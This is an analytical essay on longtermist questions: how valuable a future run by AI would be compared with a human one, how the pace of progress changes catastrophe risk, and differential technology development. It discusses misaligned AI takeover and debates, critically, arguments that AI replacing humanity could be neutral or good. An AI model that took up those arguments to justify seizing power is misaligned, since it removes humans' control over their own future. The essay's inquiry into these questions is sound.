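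Background risk makes w matter much more. A nuclear war or pandemic that ended civilisation might leave none of the future's value, whereas an AI takeover would leave a share w of it. If w is 0.9, a 0.1 percent risk of losing everything is as bad as a 1 percent risk of takeover. If w is above about 0.91, the best delay in the table's last column is zero. An impartial longtermist who thinks w is high could therefore want AI soon, since even an AI that replaced humanity would make an empty universe less likely. This is a better argument for speed than the claim that only living people are at stake, because it doesn't require w to be almost exactly 1.

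The value of w can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If AI would make better use of the universe than people would, w is above 1 and a takeover is a gain on the impersonal view, regardless of what happens to people alive at the time. If AI would fill space with suffering, w is negative. At w = −1, a 10 percent risk of takeover is an expected loss of 20 percent.

### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

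If well-being requires consciousness and the AI systems have none, w is zero no matter how impressive their civilisation is. Bostrom called such a world a "Disneyland without children".

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argued that consciousness probably isn't rare. ("Unaligned" AIs have preferences that differ from those of humans.) Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness evolved more than once. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, which software could do as well as neurons. An AI with strange goals could be conscious too. A machine that wants only to make paperclips might take conscious satisfaction in each one, as a person might in a luxury watch.

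The octopus is modest evidence about AI consciousness. It suggests that evolution can produce consciousness by separate routes in animals with nervous systems, but AI systems are built differently and for different purposes. Theories of consciousness are more relevant, but they disagree, and a particular AI might meet one theory's criteria but not another's.

If the AI systems have a 70 percent chance of being conscious, and their future would be as good as a human one if they are, then w is 0.7. Barnett considered this figure and replied that AI minds might also be more conscious than people, or produce more value per unit of energy. For w to reach 1, a future run by conscious AIs would have to be about 1.4 times as good as a human one. It might be that good, but the possibility that the AIs are conscious is no reason to expect it.

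Doubts about machine consciousness also affect the value of a human-run future, because most of the people in Bostrom's largest estimates are simulations. If no computer can support a conscious mind, only the biological people in a human-run future would count, and an AI-run future would have no value. If some computers can and others can't, people in control could try to find out which ones can before building them across the galaxies, but an AI that didn't care about consciousness would have no reason to check.

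Being conscious also does not guarantee a good life. Dylan Richardson suggested that AI minds could be far stranger than Barnett imagines, with experiences that start and end with each task, or with agony that only human approval relieves. Some of these possibilities would put w near zero, and others well below zero.

### What the AI would want

Even conscious AI systems might create little value if they controlled the universe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Barnett's 2024 essay, expects nearly all the value in a very large future to come from someone deliberately trying to create it. He thinks experiences that occur as a by-product of economic activity will add almost nothing by comparison, because a computer designed to support wonderful lives could produce so much more value than one designed to make goods. Two civilisations that both try to create good experiences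 might still differ a hundredfold in how much good they get from the same amount of computing, because they disagree about which experiences are best. In that case w would be 0.01.

Barnett thinks this is too optimistic about humans. Few people are utilitarians. Many want to keep nature as it is even if wild animals suffer, and the most common reason people bring other conscious creatures into existence is to use them, for example as meat. He expects people who controlled AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. He thinks AI systems trained on human writing would pick up human moral concepts and could easily come to care more about general happiness than people do.

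Greenblatt answers that selfishness reduces the value of both futures, so the comparison depends on the altruistic minority in each. That minority may have disproportionate influence. If 90 percent of people want land on Earth and the prettiest stars, the 10 percent who want vast amounts of computing for good purposes may be able to buy it cheaply. Barnett responded that happiness counts the same whether a selfish or an altruistic agent produces it. That is true, but the number of happy beings also matters, and ten billion selfish people can enjoy only ten billion lives, however rich they are.

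Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave a toy model of why an accidental change of values is usually bad. In the model, a million value systems fit humanity's general moral concepts, and people actually hold a thousand of them, including yours. An aligned AI gives each of the thousand equal weight, so yours gets a thousandth. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million, so yours gets a millionth on average. From your point of view, the aligned future is a thousand times better. The same reasoning applies to utilitarianism.

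The result depends on the assumption that values are drawn at random. If there were a 10 percent chance that training on human writing reproduced the human mixture of values, the ratio would fall from a thousand to about ten. Barnett also rejects the assumption that utilitarianism is an arbitrary point among a million. He thinks creating many good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of conscious minds would arrive at. Shah agreed that the toy model didn't represent his full view and was unsure how much of an accident human utilitarianism was. But he thought pleasure, pain and empathy helped explain it, and that an AI lacking any of these was less likely to end up with the same values.

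A selection effect also complicates Barnett's optimism about training, because the relevant systems are the ones that have seized power. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, where misaligned means egregiously going against their developers' intentions. It predicts that the future would be much less good after such an event, even if humans survive. Most AI systems might have decent values while the few that would take over do not. Good behaviour by ordinary systems is therefore stronger evidence that a takeover is unlikely than that one would turn out well.

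An AI civilisation would also have to last, and *A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* argues that it might not. Billions of years of evolution may have given living things traits that matter for survival, that nobody has identified and that an AI might lack. The essay gives the example of imaginary ants that are as intelligent as pigeons but lack the instincts to dig nests or tend their young. They replace ordinary ants and soon die out. The comparison seems weak, since an AI that could defeat humanity could presumably work out that it needed things like power stations. The essay also argues, more plausibly, that an AI might refuse to change itself and stagnate, or change itself so freely that it degenerates. Either would lower w, but the essay gives no way to tell how likely they are.

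### Whose standards

Some longtermists reply to Barnett that they can only judge the future by their own values, and that AI systems probably won't share those values. Barnett answers that this abandons impartial utilitarianism for a preference about species. He also asked Shah why the same reasoning didn't count against ordinary generational change. Everyone alive will die, their descendants will have somewhat different values, and utilitarianism barely existed as a doctrine 500 or 1,000 years ago.

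Shah said he would object if later generations came to believe that war was the only glory and that they had a duty to enslave their enemies. He worries about this less than about unaligned AI because he shares far more background with future humans. This is a difference of degree, which is compatible with Barnett's point that an AI trained on human culture shares some of that background too.

Anyone estimating w has to use their own values. A utilitarian who counts a paperclip-maker's happiness but not its paperclips is doing so, without favouring human bodies. People with different values may therefore reach different figures for w even if they agree on every fact about AI. Someone who values friendship, humour or a connection to human history will usually arrive at a lower figure than someone who counts only pleasure. People can also simply want humanity to continue, but they should argue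 for that view openly, because the size of the future doesn't support it.

### Ignorance and equality

Barnett concludes from this uncertainty that preventing unaligned AI is plausibly about neutral for a utilitarian. But being unsure whether w is high or low is different from knowing that it is 1. Even if the plausible values averaged exactly 1, letting AI take over would be a poor choice for anyone who could learn more first.

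Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8. An AI takeover then has an expected value of 1, the same as human control. But if people stayed in control, worked out which value was correct and handed over only if w was 1.8, they could expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.4. Relatedly, Greenblatt says that if he shared Barnett's expectations about humans and AI, he would want humanity to hand most resources to a carefully built successor whose moral views people could agree were broadly reasonable.

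Waiting has no advantage if people would never hand over control to AI whatever they learned, and its advantage shrinks with every year of background risk. But because waiting can have an advantage, believing that AI could be better than humanity isn't by itself a reason to rush.

Some people hope humanity will deliberately hand the future over to AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI that deserves to inherit the future. One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, objected that AI could simply be a tool for human flourishing. The article sides with the critics and calls for a new humanism. Supporters of a worthy successor have at least as much reason as anyone to oppose an accidental takeover, since a careless process is unlikely to produce the AI they want.

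They also need a standard of worthiness. *Alignment and succession* argues against picking a single quantity, such as complexity or a formal measure of intelligence, and maximising it. A commenter agreed, but said that successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity, needn't involve maximising anything. The commenter's example was replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. The commenter would also gladly see a greatly improved forest replace many poorer ones, but not all of them, because variety has value. By that standard, a future with both humans and AI would probably be better than one with AI alone.

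Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that such ideas spread because they relieve the distress of thinking about AI risk, by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. He may well be right, which is a reason to examine the ideas carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false. People have equally obvious motives for believing their own species is irreplaceable.

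### Estimating w

Few people have put numbers on w. In one online exchange, a critic of the replacement argument guessed that AI systems that seized power would achieve 10 to 30 percent of the value of human control. The other participant, who was much more sympathetic to unaligned AI, estimated that it would be 15 percent as valuable as aligned AI built at the same time. This participant gave extra weight to people and communities that exist today, so the estimate isn't purely impersonal. If w is between 0.1 and 0.3, a 10 percent takeover risk means an expected loss of 7 to 9 percent of the future's value, so Barnett's objection changes little.

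Because w is a ratio, it also depends on how well humans would do. Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* includes two people's rough estimates of how good the future would be without an AI takeover, approximately as a share of the best achievable. One person's estimates range from 0.14 to 0.27 and the other's from 0.04 to 0.07, depending on when AI arrives. These are low mainly because both expect people to empower poor values or reason badly about better ones. If an AI-run future scored 0.02 on the same scale, w would be about 0.1 with a human score of 0.21 and nearly 0.5 with a human score of 0.044. Pessimism about humanity therefore raises w and weakens the impersonal case for preventing a takeover.

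Several kinds of evidence could shift these guesses. A well-supported theory of consciousness that applied to software would help most, because it could rule out a w of zero or make it likely. An AI's reports of feelings would help much less if it had learned from human writing how people describe theirs. Experiments could test whether systems that deceive or disobey their developers still show concern for others, and whether that concern survives further training. The type of training also matters, since Forethought notes that present systems learn a great deal about human values from text, and that a system trained from scratch to win strategy games would be much harder to teach those values. It would also help to know whether thoughtful people from different cultures come to agree about what is good, and how much very rich people spend on others.

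Such evidence cannot matter to someone who has already settled w by definition. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes the prevailing approach as avoiding futures of roughly zero value, and gives misaligned AI takeover as an example alongside extinction. The post that introduces the series, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, is more precise and counts disempowerment by a "valueless superintelligence" as a failure to survive. Anyone who treats the whole probability of takeover as the probability of a worthless future ignores the word "valueless" and assumes that w is 0.

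Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and also events that permanently and drastically curtail its potential, which a galaxy of unconscious factories would surely do. Concluding from the quoted phrase that an AI takeover can't be an existential catastrophe is therefore the opposite mistake. Calling all opposition to replacement speciesist makes the same error, because many opponents object because they expect the AI's future to contain very little happiness. Asking what a person would need to learn about AI systems to change their value of w is a way to check for either mistake.

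## How the pace of progress changes the total risk of catastrophe

The timing formulas above use a fixed background risk, such as 0.1 percent a year. But most of that risk comes from things people have built, so changing the pace of progress should change the risk too. Progress adds new dangers, but it also provides the means, and perhaps the willingness, to remove old ones.

### A year gained or a year lost

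Toby Ord's essay on advancing progress, written for Forethought, begins with the usual argument for speeding it up. If life is generally improving, advancing progress by a year makes people at every later date better off than they would have been. Ord objects that this argument leaves out how humanity will end.

Suppose a civilisation has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. Advancing progress by a year means skipping the year worth 1. If the civilisation ends on a fixed date, it gains a year worth 6, and the total rises to 20. But if something it discovers in the year worth 5 destroys it, the end also comes a year sooner. That leaves years worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14.

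If humanity's end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality with a year at the final quality, which could be far higher. But if the end date also comes a year sooner, humanity only loses a year at today's quality. Ord compares this loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

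The death of the sun, an asteroid or a supervolcano would end humanity at a fixed time, however fast we progress. Nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow decay into bureaucracy would probably come sooner if progress were faster. Ord doesn't estimate which kind of end is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. Advancing progress can still be worthwhile despite this uncertainty. If the final year would be ten times as good as the present one, advancing progress is worthwhile in expectation as long as the chance of a fixed end is above 10 percent.

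Toby Ord thinks economists missed the possibility that faster progress could also bring humanity's end closer, because their models usually assume an endless future, so there is always more of it to bring forward. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which each year's gain comes from the next year and the debt never falls due. Discounting future well-being also hides the problem, but then the argument for progress rests on impatience. Two centuries of rising living standards show that progress has improved life, but they can't show whether it has also brought the end closer.

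### Hurrying through a dangerous state

Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace the single end date with a hazard rate, the yearly chance of catastrophe, that depends on technology. In their simplest model, humanity passes through a series of technology levels, each with its own hazard rate. Each level includes both protective abilities, such as detecting new diseases, and dangerous ones, such as engineering them.

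Let A be the technology level, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level, and s(A) the speed at which technology is advancing when it gets there. The time humanity spends near a level is proportional to 1 ÷ s(A), so the cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ s(A) dA

Humanity has to pass through every level at any pace. Going faster means spending less time at each, which reduces X.

Suppose humanity faces 50 years at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, then 50 years at 0.4 percent, and is then safe. The cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, and the chance of survival is about 78 percent. At double speed, each stage lasts 25 years and the chance of survival rises to about 88 percent. At half speed, it falls to about 61 percent.

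The faster world enters the more dangerous stage after 25 years instead of 50, and until about year 69 it is more likely than the slower one to have had a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this reverses the usual argument, because someone who cares mostly about the near future may have reason to slow technology down, while concern for the distant future favours speeding it up.

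Stopping altogether is worse in the long run. If humanity stayed in the first stage forever, the hazard would remain at 0.1 percent, and catastrophe would eventually be certain. For the first 250 years, though, that world would be more likely to have survived than one that continued at the original pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

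In this model, a temporary acceleration always reduces the cumulative risk if that risk is finite. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary acceleration doesn't change its probability, but a permanent one might. Suppose the hazard halves every time technology doubles. If each doubling takes the same time, each adds half as much risk as the last, so the total is finite and the civilisation has a chance of lasting. If each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, each adds the same amount of risk, so the total grows without limit and catastrophe is certain, even though the technologies are identical.

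### How both results can be true

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster progress cannot raise the probability of catastrophe in this model, and Ord shows that it can shorten humanity's future by a year. Both results can hold because the probability of a catastrophe is separate from its timing. If some future technology is bound to destroy humanity, the probability of catastrophe is 100 percent at any pace, but faster progress gives people less time to live before it happens.

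A short calculation covers both results. Let v be the value of the present year, h the chance of catastrophe this year, and V the value of the future from next year onwards if humanity gets that far. Without any advancement, humanity gets v now and then has a 1 − h chance of getting V. If it could skip straight to next year's technology, and so avoid this year's risk, it would get V at once. The difference between the two is

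hV − v

If the hazard is zero until the fatal discovery, skipping a year avoids no risk and loses that year's value, as Ord found. If the hazard stays at 0.1 percent a year forever and life never improves, the expected future is 1,000 years long. Skipping a year then gains one year in expectation and loses one, so speed makes no difference. If the hazard is 0.1 percent now but is about to rise permanently to 1 percent, the expected future is only about 100 years, and skipping a year causes a net loss of about nine tenths of a year's value. But if humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving for another million years, skipping a year with a 0.1 percent hazard gains about 650 years in expectation and loses one.

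In this model, advancing progress therefore never loses more than a year's value and may gain a great deal. (If factory farming makes the present year bad on balance, skipping it would be a gain even with a moving end date.) Longtermists who think a long future is reasonably likely would then have strong reason to favour speed. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that skipping a year also skips its risk.

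### Whether wealth buys safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect that the hazard will ever fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up to reach safety relies on what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a "blind hope". Their second model gives a reason for that hope, even if each new technology by itself makes the world more dangerous.

They imagine a planner who decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. Giving up consumption could mean paying to detect pandemics, or banning a profitable but dangerous process. If A is the most that people could consume and x is the fraction they actually consume, then consumption C and the hazard rate δ are

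C = A x

δ = k A^α x^β

where k sets the overall level of danger, α is how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β is how strongly restraint lowers it. The model requires β to be greater than α. This means that if people kept consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety, the hazard would fall. Without that condition, the only way to avoid catastrophe would be to reduce consumption towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as the destruction of civilisation by other means.

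How much consumption the planner gives up for safety depends on γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. An extra dollar of consumption is worth C^(−γ), where C is current consumption. If γ is 1.5, doubling everyone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to about 35 percent of what it was. Rich people therefore lose little by giving up some consumption, and they also have more to live for. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe safety as a luxury. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the same tendency, in earlier models by Aschenbrenner and the economist Charles Jones, a "pivot to safety".

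At first, people are poor enough that the planner accepts every new technology, and the hazard rises. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a *Kuznets curve*, and some find one in pollution, which tends to rise as countries industrialise and fall once they are rich.

A falling hazard isn't enough for long-run survival, because it also has to fall quickly enough. Once the planner has begun to spend on safety, the best policy satisfies

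δ = C^(1−γ) ÷ (βv*)

where v* is the value the planner places on the whole future, after discounting. If γ is above 1, v* approaches a ceiling while C^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero, so the hazard falls exponentially as consumption grows and the cumulative risk is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1 ÷ time, which is too slow. If γ is below 1, v* eventually grows at the same rate as C^(1−γ), and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. So humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1.

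Macroeconomists' estimates of γ are often between 1 and 2, which supports the optimistic case. But these estimates come from how people at present incomes respond to ordinary gains and losses, and the model applies them to people many times richer. A γ above 1 also puts an upper limit on how good consumption can make life, so faster growth mostly brings forward gains that people would have had anyway. For a longtermist, the lasting benefit of faster growth then has to come from a better chance of survival.

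### What a ten-year leap would achieve

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this model from 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They assume 2 percent growth, a 2 percent discount rate, γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2. They calibrate the hazard to be about 0.1 percent a year in 2024 and to peak around 2049. The chance of surviving indefinitely from 2024 is then about 65 percent.

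They next suppose that technology leaps forward ten years overnight. Humanity skips a decade in which the hazard would have started at 0.1 percent a year and grown by 2 percent annually. This lowers the cumulative risk by 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small effect for such an enormous change, given Ord's estimate of the effort that even one year's advancement might take. The effect is small because the leap removes ten years of risk, while more than nine tenths of the cumulative risk comes after 2049 and is spread over centuries. In the long run, the simulated hazard takes about 170 years to halve.

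A permanent speed-up would reduce the risk much more. Permanently doubling the growth rate would at least halve the time spent at every level of technology, and therefore the cumulative risk, raising the chance of survival from 65 percent to 81 percent or more. Permanently halving the growth rate would lower the chance of survival to 42 percent or less, and extremely slow growth could eliminate it. With these numbers, if technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, that power would have to be greater than 5 for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely.

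The prospect of faster growth also makes people safer before the growth arrives, because a planner who expects a better future will give up more to protect it. But a planner who cares more about the future will do the same. In the model, making everyone permanently richer affects safety policy in a similar way to a proportional cut in the discount rate. A longtermist who accepts the model could therefore try to persuade governments to be more patient instead of trying to speed up growth.

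In the simulation, those governments must sacrifice a lot of consumption for safety. After the peak, the fraction of possible consumption that people enjoy falls by at least 1.2 percent a year. A century later, they would be giving up at least around 70 percent of what they could consume. Their consumption would still grow by about 0.8 percent a year in the long run, but most of the benefit of growth would go to safety.

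### When the danger comes from the steps

So far the hazard has depended on which technologies exist. It may instead come from the act of developing them, as with a risky experiment in a virology lab. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this transition risk by making the hazard proportional to s^ζ, the speed of progress raised to the power ζ (zeta). The cumulative risk then becomes

X = ∫ f(A) × s(A)^(ζ−1) dA

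where f(A) is how dangerous the steps are at each level. Without any policy response, doubling the speed multiplies the risk by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 0.5, the risk falls by about 30 percent. If ζ is 1, it stays the same, and if ζ is 2, it doubles.

A ζ of 1 means that two experiments carry the same total risk whether people run them together or one after the other. Jones makes this assumption in modeling AI risk. If ζ is above 1, running them together is more dangerous, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the first before starting the second.

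In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the 2019 post in which Aschenbrenner (username leopold) introduced his first draft, a forum user called riceissa compared state risk and transition risk to crossing a street in the rain. State risk is like falling rain. Someone who runs gets less wet, because less rain falls on them before they reach the other side. Transition risk with a ζ of 1 is like raindrops hanging motionless in the air, because the person would hit the same number of drops at any speed.

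If all the risk comes from new steps, the safest choice is never to take another one. But taking them slowly isn't necessarily safer than taking them quickly. With a ζ below 1, stopping would be the safest option and going slowly would be the most dangerous.

A policy response can make faster development safer. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens, for instance, protects against every virology experiment under way, so running two experiments at once shortens the time the monitoring has to be paid for. When safety measures work like this and the planner has already begun to adopt them, a brief acceleration lowers the risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1), which is 5 with the values of β and γ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. They acknowledge that other measures, such as protective equipment for each lab, have to be bought again for every experiment. The threshold also remains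 1 until the planner begins giving up consumption for safety, which doesn't happen until about 2049 in their simulation, so the higher threshold is of little help in deciding whether to accelerate now.

### The safest speed

The real world presumably contains both kinds of risk. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask what growth rate would minimise the total, and they describe this rate as typically positive and possibly high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a business site, they explain that the safest rate can be finite if the danger of experiments rises more than proportionally with their pace, but that it stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all".

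A simplified version shows what the answer depends on. Let a be the yearly state risk and b the yearly transition risk at today's speed. If progress goes s times as fast as now, the risk per unit of progress is

(a + b s^ζ) ÷ s

For a ζ above 1, this is lowest when

s = [a ÷ ((ζ − 1) b)]^(1/ζ)

The table gives the safest speed as a multiple of the present one, assuming that all technologies move together and safety policy doesn't respond.

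| Share of today's risk that comes from new steps | ζ = 1.5 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Slowing down reduces the total risk when the share of today's risk that comes from new steps is greater than 1/ζ. That share must be more than half if ζ is 2, and more than two thirds if ζ is 1.5. If ζ is 1 or less, slowing down does not reduce the total risk unless people use the extra time to make the steps safer.

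2PM's commentary goes well beyond the paper by claiming that "slower progress only becomes safer under extremely narrow conditions". The conditions in the table don't look narrow. If the safest speed is above zero, permanent stagnation isn't the safest option, but the safest speed could still be half the present one.

### Whether the time of perils will end

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that longtermists have mostly asserted, without defending it, that today's high risk is temporary, an idea known as the "time of perils". Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have defended the idea "surprisingly little, for its importance", and offer the policy model as a defence. They believe their current model avoids a criticism Thorstad made of an earlier draft.

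His objection could weaken the case for caution as much as the case for speed. If the hazard stays at 0.1 percent a year forever, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years. Eliminating this year's risk would add one year on average. This might still be worth a lot, but it isn't the astronomical gain that longtermists usually have in mind.

One reply is that a longtermist can concentrate on the possibility that the perils are temporary, because that is where the choice matters most. But even if catastrophe is inevitable, people can still affect how long it takes to arrive. Benjamin Todd raised this in the 2019 discussion, asking whether humanity might have tens of millions of years ahead even if it couldn't last forever. Aschenbrenner answered that a world where humanity lasts for a very long time is worth far more than one doomed to catastrophe, though he wanted to think more about cases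 like Todd's. These cases can favour slowness, because when γ is below 1, a civilisation that stopped at a low and fairly safe level of technology could expect to last much longer than one that hurried to a permanently higher hazard.

Some evidence suggests that people spend more on safety as they get richer. Three hundred years ago, almost nobody had the concept of a man-made existential catastrophe, and nobody appears to have tried to prevent one. Ord estimates that in 2020 people spent about $100 million, or roughly a millionth of the world's output, specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this estimate leaves out a great deal, including the output that societies forgo because of regulation and work aimed mainly at smaller disasters. The increase fits their model, but people are still very far from giving up most of their potential consumption for safety.

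The comparison with pollution also has limits. People can see smog, and they can see the air improve after a new law, but an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so nobody can learn from an earlier one. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in his first draft that catastrophe might be unavoidable if larger economies are much more dangerous and the returns to research diminish quickly.

### Rivalry between countries

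Carl Shulman, quoted by another forum user in the 2019 discussion, argues that the early version of the model assumed away "approximately all of the problem". A single planner choosing for the whole world would never have built nuclear weapons to use in a war. It would have prepared for COVID-19 after the SARS outbreak, and would be spending far more on clean energy and AI safety. But even the largest country contains only a small part of the people a global catastrophe would kill, and politicians care more about their own careers and terms of office than about the national interest. States also build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and they may still fear this however rich they become. Shulman concludes that people could have both high consumption and very low risk if they solved these problems, and that if they don't, their level of consumption isn't the main factor.

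Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could weaken or even reverse their result, and they cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley which argues that governments spend far too little on existential safety even by conventional standards. But they argue that slowing technology would reduce the risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner.

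Different kinds of government failure change the result in different ways. Suppose first that governments always give a global catastrophe only a tenth of the weight that the planner would. With the simulation's other numbers unchanged, the hazard would keep rising for about a century, to almost 0.9 percent a year, and the chance of survival would be roughly 11 percent instead of 65 percent. Permanently doubling the growth rate would still raise that chance to about 33 percent, because governments would still become more careful as they got richer. A ten-year leap would add only about 0.1 percentage points, whereas better cooperation that led governments to give catastrophe its full weight would add more than 50.

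The result is different if fear of rivals stops governments from becoming more careful at all. The hazard then rises with technology forever, and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Faster progress only brings it closer, as in Ord's case of the moving end date. Speeding up is even worse if safety depends on things that improve at their own pace, such as trust between governments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster technology turns a survivable future into certain catastrophe. Shulman's objection is therefore stronger as a claim that rivalry will keep wealth from turning into safety in the future than as a claim that governments are careless now.

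### Whether AI fits the model

The 2019 discussion also raised the problem that AI may arrive before any of the benefits of wealth. The model's graphs covered hundreds of years, but riceissa thought the fate of AI would be settled within 20 to 100. Over the next century alone, faster growth appeared to increase the risk of extinction. Alex HT, a commenter defending the model, agreed that the long-term benefits would never materialise if AI came that soon. Recent scenarios widen the mismatch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), uses a forecast by the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything in 18 months, but the simulated hazard doesn't begin to fall until about 2049.

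The discussion also showed that how much stopping growth would reduce risk depends on where today's risk comes from. Citing Ord's estimate of roughly a 19 percent chance of a man-made existential catastrophe within a century, riceissa suggested that stopping growth might cut it to between 0.3 and 4 percent, mainly by preventing dangerous AI. Philip Trammell replied that most of the 19 percent comes from technologies that don't exist yet. He thought the present hazard might be 1 percent per century, mostly from sources such as existing nuclear weapons and an unstable climate, and that stopping growth might reduce it only to 0.8 percent.

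Trammell is right that a forecast for the century is different from the hazard today. But his figures also imply that waiting adds little risk. At 1 percent per century, a year's delay adds only about a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe, a tenth of the rate in his later simulation. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* makes a similar objection, that the case for speed probably fails if risk is low now and AI will bring a very high peak. In a model with only state risk, a high peak is no reason to delay, because humanity must cross it eventually and waiting doesn't lower it. It becomes a reason if people can lower the peak by spending more on safety before they reach it.

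AI also creates both kinds of risk, since it can be dangerous to have a model of a given ability (state risk) and to train a more capable one (transition risk). In Gan's model, slowing down spreads the same steps over more months. This leaves the transition risk unchanged, which amounts to assuming that ζ is 1, but gives the state risk longer to build up. Delay therefore reduces the total risk only if safety research makes the AI models or the steps less dangerous.

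People disagree about whether faster economic growth helps AI safety research. In a 2019 discussion, riceissa cited Wei Dai's argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower growth would give safety more time to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that unsafe AI also gains more from extra computing power and that work on it is easier to divide among many researchers. Alex HT replied to riceissa that progress on safety depends on how much work people do, not how many years they have, and that a poorer world might waste the extra time. Both sides could be right about different delays, since a recession would leave less money for safety research, but holding back the most advanced AI systems might not.

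If the background risk of catastrophe from sources other than AI is low, a little safety progress is enough to justify a delay. Suppose that deploying advanced AI now would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, waiting ten years improves humanity's chances as long as safety work reduces the AI risk to below about 9.1 percent. If the background risk is instead Trammell's 1 percent per century, the AI risk need only fall below about 9.9 percent.

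## Speeding some technologies ahead of others

The argument that faster growth brings safety sooner is based on the assumption that all technologies advance together. The principle of differential technological development is to change the order in which technologies arrive, which might reduce the risk without anyone having to decide how fast progress as a whole should go. Longtermists who disagree about pace mostly accept the principle but often disagree about how to apply it.

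### From defensive warfare to d/acc

The idea is much older than the phrase. Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, may have been among the first to try it. They urged rulers not to attack their neighbours, and developed and taught methods of defensive warfare, hoping to make aggression impractical.

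Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Existential risks*, argues that if a technology is feasible and profitable, somebody will probably build it despite a ban. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with microscopic robots that copy themselves in the wild. Bostrom thought people had more influence over how quickly technologies arrive and in what order, so they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

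In the same passage, Bostrom recommended getting superintelligence early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it first would shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of self-copying robots and the arrival of defences against them. By 2014, twelve years later, he was much less keen on haste. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he judged faster progress in computer hardware to be probably bad on the impersonal view, because it would bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers build it by brute force, with less understanding. He apparently still held the same principle but had changed his mind about which danger was larger.

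Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing early. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people from a hazard. Safety technologies make the hazard itself less dangerous. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, do the same job at lower risk. Their model of success is climate policy, where low-emission energy shows that changing a technology's timing can limit harm. The approach requires foreseeing a technology's effects and altering its timing, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, make the same case under a new name.

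Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He adds the condition that defences should work without giving a central authority more control. He thinks the authority itself is often a source of danger, and that free societies do best where defence is easy. This conflicts with Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to pursue vigorously, which included surveillance. Nielsen also expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

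### Building defences or holding back dangers

People who want faster development can read the principle as a reason to build defences sooner, while people who want slower development can read it as a reason to hold back dangerous capabilities. Buterin began much closer to the first reading. He thinks delaying technology in general is very harmful, and that such a delay cannot last in a free world because whoever cheats gets ahead.

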